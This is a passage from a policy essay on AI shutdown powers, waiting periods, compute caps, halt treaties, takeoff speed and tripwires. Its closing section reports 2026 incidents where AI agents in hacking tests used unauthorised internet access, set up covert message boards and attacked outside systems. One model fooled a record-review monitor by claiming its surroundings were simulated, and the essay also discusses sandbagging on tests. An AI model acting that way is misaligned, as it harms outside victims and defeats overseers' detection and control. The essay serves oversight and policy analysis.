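Officials' incentives differ from companies' but are not always better. Officials would not lose revenue from a shutdown, and voters would blame them for a disaster, so they might halt a system on thin evidence. They might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. In Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

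The federal bill answers the first part of this objection and some of the second. One named official decides, after consulting two others, and chooses from a short list of measures. The bill does much less to define when a halt is justified. A loss-of-control scenario doesn't have to involve any minimum level of harm, so a hostile Secretary could probably find one at any large AI company in most months. The main protection would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate, which a court would interpret only after the system was shut down.

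The power to suspend accounts has also received too little attention. After a covered incident, an order could require the company to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's own terms of service. An official could use this power to stop a criminal gang within hours, but also to cut off a troublesome journalist. The bill gives only the company a right to petition or go to court. The account's owner, or a hospital that lost its scheduling system, would need some other legal ground to challenge the order.

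American law has long allowed officials in emergencies to order a shutdown before any hearing, though civil libertarians have reason to worry about this. Since 1977, federal inspectors have been able to immediately halt a surface coal mine that puts the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 because the mine's owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards. An owner who asks for temporary relief must get an answer within five days, the same period as in the AI bill.

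The mining law is more careful in other ways. It requires an imminent danger to people or the environment, whereas the AI bill can cover an incident that is over and caused no harm. Halted mining can restart once an inspector finds that the danger has ended, or after 30 days if officials have not held a public hearing. Congress could add all three provisions to the AI bill without delaying a shutdown order.

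Free speech protections could make a shutdown order harder to defend in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to get a quick court decision and prove that the film was not protected speech. Courts have not settled how far free speech protections extend to an AI model's output. If the output is protected, an order that shut down a widely used model for weeks before a judge reviewed it might not be upheld, while an order lasting a few days would have a better chance.

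The sponsors reply that without a clear power, officials would have to rely on an unclear one. Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, and the June order supports his argument because officials issued it under a law meant for something else. He tells companies that dislike the bill that the choice is between one federal rule and fifty state ones.

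Mark Beall heads the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill. He compares a shutdown power to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop, and he expects developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. That may be true when the developer holds the switch, but customers have less reason to welcome one held by a government that might use it unpredictably.

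Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is evidence that people want the capability to exist, but it doesn't show whom they would trust to use it. Kennedy's bill would also meet the requirement those voters supported.

A compromise would let officials halt a system immediately but let judges decide how long the halt lasts. Federal judges already issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, and those orders normally expire after 14 days unless the judge renews them. An AI shutdown order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it. In the imagined hospital case, officials could still act immediately on 21 March, but by 24 March they would have to show a judge the hidden bills. The company would know when it might next be able to restart, and a Secretary acting out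 of spite could stop a system for at most three days before having to explain why.

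## Waiting periods and halts on building stronger AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would delay or halt work on the next AI system, rather than shut down one that already exists. Most target recursive self-improvement. The most ambitious is a worldwide halt. The simplest is a fixed wait between finishing a model and using it for research, which doesn't require an alarm or anyone to judge whether the model is dangerous.

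### Fourteen days after training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company would not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Work on safety and security is exempt, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*.

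In the essay containing the pledge, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asks Congress for a longer wait. The proposed law would include a "speed limit" on self-improvement, starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen substantially. The limit would cover models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, and the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

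Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, but training has no obvious end. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then refine it in further rounds, saving working copies along the way. A copy saved a month before the end may already be better than anything else the company has. Because the pledge is voluntary, Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier. The limits of the exemption are unclear too. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models safer, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

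Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access. They could look up which model the research teams' computing jobs were using. The proposed law would require such evaluators at every frontier company.

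Under this rule, the wait ends after 14 days, whatever testers have found. In its other halt, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

A waiting period is easier to define than a ban on self-improving AI. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, planned a bill that would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed. Such a law would have to define self-improvement, and Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human understanding the process. A waiting period avoids much of the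 need to draw a line between these cases, because a company can keep using AI in its research as long as the model is old enough.

### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company takes M days to build each generation of model and needs the previous generation's help. A waiting period of W days between generations lengthens the cycle to M + W days, so each generation takes 1 + W/M times as long.

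| Days per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 days (1.08 times as long) | 270 days (1.5 times) |
| 30 | 44 days (1.5 times) | 120 days (4 times) |
| 3 | 17 days (5.7 times) | 93 days (31 times) |

A 14-day wait hardly affects a company that builds two generations of AI a year, but it would severely restrain one that builds a generation every three days. However fast the research goes, a company can build at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. Most halts become less effective the faster the danger grows, but a fixed wait becomes more effective, much as the virus throttle stopped fast worms sooner than slow ones.

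A waiting period limits only the number of generations. A company could respond by packing more improvement into each one, since one big step requires a single wait and two small steps require two. That would probably make development less safe, because tests on one model are less informative about the next when the gap between them is wide.

Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod". Delayed neutrons would be a closer comparison, because a waiting period adds time between model generations without reducing how much further improvement each model leads to. Delayed neutrons slow a reactor only while the reaction depends on them, and a waiting period likewise slows progress much less if research can continue without the newest model.

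Research can go on, because nothing stops the company from using the model before. Gould and Bostock found that this greatly weakens the wait, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind. A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose research goes as fast as the best permitted model is capable, and without a wait that capability doubles every M days. With a wait of W days, the best permitted model is W days old. If capability now doubles every D days, the permitted model lags the newest by a factor of 2^(W/D), and research slows by the same factor:

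D = M × 2^(W/D)

D appears on both sides, so this is easiest to solve by trial and error. With a 90-day wait, a doubling time of 180 days becomes about 235 days, 30 days becomes 72, and three days becomes 28. The simple sum gave 270, 120 and 93 days. The wait still slows fast progress most, but it no longer sets a maximum speed.

More detailed forecasts also come out low. Gould and Bostock used a model of AI takeoff built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's own estimates:

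| Wait | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and both sets of figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement only weakly supports either. They also depend heavily on how long a takeoff would last, which is itself disputed. A more useful comparison is with Anthropic's other halt, the six-week training delay. Lifland estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even so, a short halt that recurs with every model seems to matter more than a long one applied to a single training run.

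### Too short, too easy to avoid, or too convenient

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the 14-day pledge lame. If six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days. Even that total assumes no progress happens during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

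Gould and Bostock measure the proposals against Amodei's own goal. In an earlier essay from September, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. They calculate that neither 14 nor 60 days comes close to that.

A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. The proposed law would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, so a 5 per cent improvement might not count. Fourteen such improvements in a row would nearly double a model's capability. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he describes as generous. An effective rule would have to measure the total improvement since the last model that went through a wait.

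Anthropic's motives for the pause are also open to question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that they rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. The company also badly needed to repair its reputation for safety. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, a response to the September essay, argues that the call to slow down might be sincere but would also help the leading labs strategically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of raising the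 field's safety standards by leading it, because leading also encourages others to race.

The rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't expect the pledge to cost much, though the shares may have been recovering from a drop the week before. A legal wait could set Anthropic back more than its competitors. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and leaving a new model idle slows a company more if it was getting more help from that model.

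Competition is a plainer explanation for the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes a race in which American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead could lose all of it in a 90-day wait that nobody else observed. The best reason to put the longer period into law is that no company loses its place if every leading company has to wait. But competition is a weak reason for choosing 14 days over, say, 21. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment that might grow longer.

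### California's cap on computing power

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker and attorney general Rob Bonta announced a bill that would restrict all research on self-improvement, including research that uses older models. The bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The labs would file monthly safety reports, which an independent party would have to verify. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

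The bill also includes a waiting period before labs can use new models for AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and possibly limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly.

A cap on computing power would close the gap that Gould and Bostock found in the waiting period, because research with last month's model also uses computing power. Lifland's group prefers such caps to the last item on Amodei's list for Congress, which would block a model that reached a given level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. An inspector can measure computing power, but nobody can yet measure safety well enough to settle an argument over whether it has kept up with capability.

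The share is a weak limit by itself, however, because the amount of computing power it allows grows with the lab's total. If that total doubles each year, officials would have to cut the share by about 16 per cent every quarter to keep the amount steady. They might not do so. Officials expected quarterly reviews of the 1988 stock market thresholds, but the thresholds then went unchanged for years. Even punctual quarterly reviews could come too late, since something that doubles every month grows eightfold between them.

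A rule that covers the five fastest labs would not go out of date, as the $100 million threshold in the federal kill switch bill could. But it would not cover the sixth-fastest lab, however dangerous that lab's work was, and it would give a lab near the cutoff a reason to look slower than it is.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from other uses of a lab's computers. When an Anthropic or OpenAI engineer asks the company's own coding agent to speed up a program, the computers do the same kind of work as they do for a paying customer. Inspectors would need to know who made the request and why, and they would have to rely on the lab's own records for that.

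KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that other California lawmakers introduced the same day, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The new legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

### A worldwide halt and the chips it depends on

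MIRI, the institute whose idea Rosenfeld built on, wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere at once. The order could fit on a page, but almost all the work is in making sure that someone would notice if a company or country ignored it.

Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of MIRI described that work in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025). Much of it concerns chips, because they are the hardest part of AI development to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Ideas and computer code are easier to hide because they can be stored on a memory stick.

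Governments would need to know where the chips are. Sales records cover the first buyer, but owners resell chips and smugglers move them across borders. One remedy is to check each chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show whether a chip has moved to another continent, but not which building it is in.

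They would also have to gather the chips into a limited number of registered data centres, since inspectors could not watch thousands of scattered server rooms. MIRI wants people to keep the use of existing AI systems, so the chips would continue to run those systems, and inspectors would have to monitor them to make sure that none was training a stronger model.

In November 2025 MIRI researchers turned these ideas into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be allowed under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be kept in a monitored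 facility. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

A rough calculation shows why such a small group of chips matters and why registration has to come first. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and it might reach 40 per cent of that in training.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
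| 1,600 | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

If governments ordered a halt without knowing where the large clusters were, a single company with 100,000 chips could break the limit within a working day. Registering and moving the chips would take months at least, so a government that waited for an emergency before starting would act too late, as the people who blocked the Slammer worm did.

The ban on research would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. A few people with a whiteboard might find a better training method, which would weaken the treaty. A tenfold gain in efficiency, for example, would let a run of 10^24 operations achieve what previously took 10^25. Governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but close surveillance of scientists would be a serious drawback of the treaty even if it worked.

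### Rivals who do not stop

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely and would lose great benefits by stopping. He also doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the most capable systems by five months at most. That is less than the lead, so American companies might observe one alone and still be ahead. But he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research at once, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal, with MIRI's treaty as one possible model. He would resume only if the talks failed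 and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping American limits on chip exports.

A halt on building AI can work despite some cheating. Suppose a country is a year behind when the halt begins, and it hides 5 per cent of its chips. If progress were proportional to computing power, it would need 20 years to reach the point where the leader stopped. It would actually take less time, because ideas matter as well as chips and the first few chips usually contribute more than the last. If progress followed the square root of computing power, catching up would take about four and a half years. That still leaves time to find the hidden site, a margin that the simulated quarantines against computer worms did not have.

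The margin shrinks if the leader stops very close to the danger. On the same assumption, a country that needs only one more month of full-speed work could finish in secret in less than five months. So an early halt is easier to police than a late one, but governments will have less evidence of danger to persuade them to agree to it.

An announced halt could also produce a magnet effect. Governments would probably negotiate a treaty in public for a year or more, which would give every company time to buy chips and start its largest training run before the halt. Agreeing on chip registration before anyone proposed a date for the halt would reduce this problem, because inspectors could at least see the rush.

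### The jump when a halt ends

A halt on training doesn't necessarily stop chip production or research, which make the next training run more powerful. Suppose each year the available computing power doubles and better methods double what each operation achieves. Without a halt, the effective size of the largest run grows fourfold in one year and 16-fold in two. After a two-year halt, a company could make the whole 16-fold jump in its first run.

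The jump doesn't make the halt pointless, because the company would be no further ahead on that date than if nobody had stopped, and safety researchers would have had two extra years. But it skips the models in between, on which those researchers would have found smaller versions of later problems. Two years of work on old models may be a poor substitute. Pent-up progress is a much smaller worry for a short wait. If capability doubles every 180 days, 14 days of progress add about 5.5 per cent.

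The 16-fold figure is probably too high, because researchers often need large training runs to find out which of their ideas work, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Governments could lower it further by restricting chip production, but that would make chips scarcer for hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses existing AI. Tighter restrictions would do more to prevent a jump but would worsen the shortage during the halt.

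A gradual restart might help more. If governments doubled the permitted size of a training run every three months, a 16-fold increase would take a year, and testers could examine each step before the next. Choosing when to begin would be harder. MIRI's treaty would last until developers could proceed without catastrophic risk, but nobody has a way to measure when that would be. Meanwhile, unused chips and ideas would accumulate, increasing the advantage of being first to break the agreement.

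## Why a fast or unforeseen takeoff could defeat a breaker

A breaker could fail during a takeoff because it halts the process too late, or because nothing trips it. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control in machines and living things, warned of both failures in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

Wiener thought that people could lose control of a machine simply by being slower than it was. By the time a driver sees a wall and stops the car, he wrote, the car may already have hit it. He also thought that people with a working off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. People can realize too late that they should have stopped even a slow machine. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed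 for maximum output, where unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

### How long a takeoff might last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so people would have time to test breakers and replace the bad ones. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People would have only the defences they had already installed.

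*Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book by the researcher Katja Grace, gives his equation for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work, so the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence does, it cancels out the added effort and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling of intelligence takes less time than the one before. Much of the dispute over takeoff speed is about which case is closest to the truth.

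Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), partly from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but humans have built cities and rockets. So fairly small changes in design can produce an enormous change in ability. The cleverer brains that evolution produced also couldn't help design the next ones, whereas an AI that does research could help design its successors.

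In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. He did not think the rapid rise of human abilities above those of chimpanzees was strong evidence that AI would make a similar jump. Evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so easy improvements to that ability could go unused for a long time. AI developers constantly look for useful improvements, so before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less.

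Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. Growth that fast would be obvious, but a company that kept its best model for its own research might make rapid progress long before the effects showed up in economic statistics.

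*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario on the grounds that scientific and engineering projects do not go from clearly subhuman AI to superhuman AI in hours or days. This objection is good as long as research depends on people and physical experiments, but it is weaker for software changes that an AI can make and test by itself.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement they could test. In 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano later settled on about 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's estimate was about twice Christiano's, the result favours his general view, but only by a factor of about two. It is also weak evidence about whether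 AI can speed up its own development.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most detailed forecasts fall in Bostrom's moderate range. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that once AI could do all AI research, there would be a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress. Even at that pace, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, people would have to make decisions much faster than their institutions were designed for.

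The companies' own evidence is mixed. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon be able to build its successors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Critics noted that the warning came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

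Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International. He may have been using the term loosely to mean any use of AI in building AI, and progress may also have sped up since the company took its measurements.

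AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If writing code is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, then limits the pace.

AI is also getting better at that work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is only about three doublings, on small tasks, so extending the trend for years would be rash. But *TasteVal*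 measures the part of research that coding tools leave to people, so it is more relevant to takeoff than the share of code that AI writes.

### Fifteen days of growth

The federal kill switch bill would give a company 15 days just to report an incident, so 15 days is a realistic delay to test. The table applies the formula 2^(D/T) to that delay and to the one hour that OpenAI's procedure can take after an alarm. The last column shows the share of the dangerous level at which a capability trigger would have to be set for a 15-day delay to end before capability reaches that level.

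| Capability doubles every | Growth in 1 hour | Growth in 15 days | Trigger needed for a 15-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.0003 times | 1.1 times | 89% of the dangerous level |
| Week | 1.004 times | 4.4 times | 23% |
| Day | 1.03 times | 32,768 times | 0.003% |

At the pace *TasteVal* measured, capability would grow little during even a slow legal process. If capability doubled daily, a breaker that relied on such a process would have to trip on systems with a tiny fraction of the dangerous capability, including much harmless software. In a very fast takeoff, a slow breaker would therefore trip either constantly or too late. A one-hour procedure would be fast enough at all three rates if someone noticed the danger at once.

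"Capability" has no agreed unit, so these figures are only a guide to how the delay matters. The formula also leaves out physical limits. If a company has to train a new model for each improvement and the training takes a month, capability can't double every day. New chips take months to make, and an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week can't finish in an hour, however clever the researcher who designed it. These limits slow growth, as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor, though a better training method could weaken them.

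The doubling time may also shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 90 days and each one takes 20 per cent less time than the last. The tenth then takes 12 days, and the twentieth, which begins less than two months after the tenth begins, takes only 31 hours. A company might test its breaker successfully for a year and find it useless the next quarter. In this model infinitely many doublings would fit into 450 days, so something would have to slow the process down. Nobody knows whether that would happen before or after AI became dangerous.

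Finally, even growth by a factor of 1.1 may be enough for a model to hide from its monitors if it could almost do so already. A delay in halting the model matters most near such a threshold, and developers may not know where the threshold is.

### Tripwires

A breaker that acts within an hour still needs a trigger. *Tripwire*, by plex and Dakara, defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and shuts the system down automatically. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the word more broadly, for mechanisms that react to failed containment or attempted misbehaviour. A tripwire might monitor the AI's actions (such as attempts to reach the internet), the content of its reasoning, or its test scores, in case they rise suspiciously fast.

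Each of these triggers covers only dangers that somebody thought to measure. The same was true of the exchange breakers that monitored prices while Knight Capital's faulty router bought and sold millions of shares. An AI may also change its behaviour when it detects a test, so a model capable of causing a disaster might be able to score badly on purpose when tested for that capability.

Tests can also be too easy. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted in a 2024 proposal that most AI evaluations use tasks much easier than causing a catastrophe. It is reassuring when a model fails these tasks, but one that passes may still be harmless. The think tank recommends "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. For example, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such a test comes much closer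 to measuring the danger itself, as the bimetal strip in a household breaker does, but it is slow and expensive. If a company can afford to run it only every three months, the test may add three months to the response delay.

The developers' response to a trip matters as much as the tripwire itself. Suppose a tripwire catches 90 per cent of dangerous versions of a model, and after each trip the developers adjust the training and try again. If their adjustments don't remove the danger, there is a 65 per cent chance that a dangerous version will pass within ten attempts. The developers would then have selected a model for its ability to avoid the tripwire. A clean result after a trip is therefore weak evidence that the danger is gone, so a restart rule should require developers to explain why the tripwire tripped.

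### The fire-alarm argument

Even if people see signs of danger, they may not act on them. Yudkowsky explained why in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which starts from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke. If three students had each decided independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups.

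Each student checked the others' reactions to judge whether the smoke was serious, and they all looked calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He thought experts would keep disagreeing about each new result until very late, possibly until after someone had built AGI.

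He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to foresee it. Fermi said in 1939 he was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one in Chicago.

Grace replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often act on dangers without a single clear signal. Evidence can build up until a group responds, and people can make it easier to speak up early or create a substitute for an alarm. This is encouraging for anyone designing a breaker, because a threshold that companies agree on beforehand is such a substitute. If everyone has promised to stop at a certain test result, an engineer who calls for a halt doesn't have to persuade unworried colleagues that the danger is real.

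Yudkowsky was describing what happens by default, and Grace was describing what people could do about it, so their views conflict less than they seem to. But agreeing on a threshold still won't help with a danger that nobody has defined.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered or targeted outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are the best evidence so far of how long people take to notice that an AI is acting outside its permitted limits. The models ran without the safeguards that companies apply to public versions.

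OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an AI agent first left a message for other agents in a system not meant for messages. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not see their significance.

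On 27 June, 12 days before the first attack on an outside system, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced it to the agents' improvised message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop. The sensor had worked, so Wiener's warning about missing information doesn't apply to this part of the incident. The staff were like the students in the smoky room, except that they had an actual alarm.

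On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the system that hosted the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. This in effect halted the process, but OpenAI resumed testing without understanding what had gone wrong. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

The attacks on outside systems lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face, the victim, spotted the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the detection to a system that uses AI to pick out suspicious patterns in security records. The company didn't yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day.

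The table compares this case with the others whose dates are public. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing models made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Incident | Outside activity began | Developer or tester noticed | How they found out | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 July | 19 July | Security alert | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three | April for the earliest | 24 July | Review of old test records | About 3 months for the earliest |
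| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Further search of records | About 7 months |
| Google | May | Late July | Notice from the testing firm | About 2 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Security team's general monitoring | 3 days |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs, which the company began only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The search found three incidents within two days, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. It missed a fourth incident, which turned up in August while staff were gathering records for METR's investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

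Google's incidents came from the same faulty test arrangements, which an outside firm called Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the relevant labs in late July. Meta confirmed to Fortune in August that it had a similar case, and Google confirmed its incidents in September.

AISI was much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. Meanwhile, a human maintainer of an outside software project had rejected harmful code that one agent submitted. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

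These delays would matter a great deal in a takeoff. If an AI's capability doubled every week, it would grow 1.3-fold in AISI's three days, 2.7-fold in OpenAI's ten and about 380-fold in two months. None of the models in these incidents was improving itself, and the companies have since added monitoring, so these figures illustrate how dangerous slow detection could be and are not a forecast. Typical delays may also be longer than those listed, because the table can include only incidents that somebody found.

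Better monitoring would have caught most of these cases. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. But one of its new monitors for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the most worrying case. That monitor reads the model's reasoning, which repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and it treated the claim as true. The company also admits that it had not anticipated such cases in its tests before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise in which there were some signs that the internet was real and the task had no permitted solution.

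Some of the AI models stopped without a breaker. Google's model and one of Anthropic's ended their attacks after detecting that they had entered real companies' systems. But when Anthropic reran its model from earlier points in the same episode, the model usually continued the attack.

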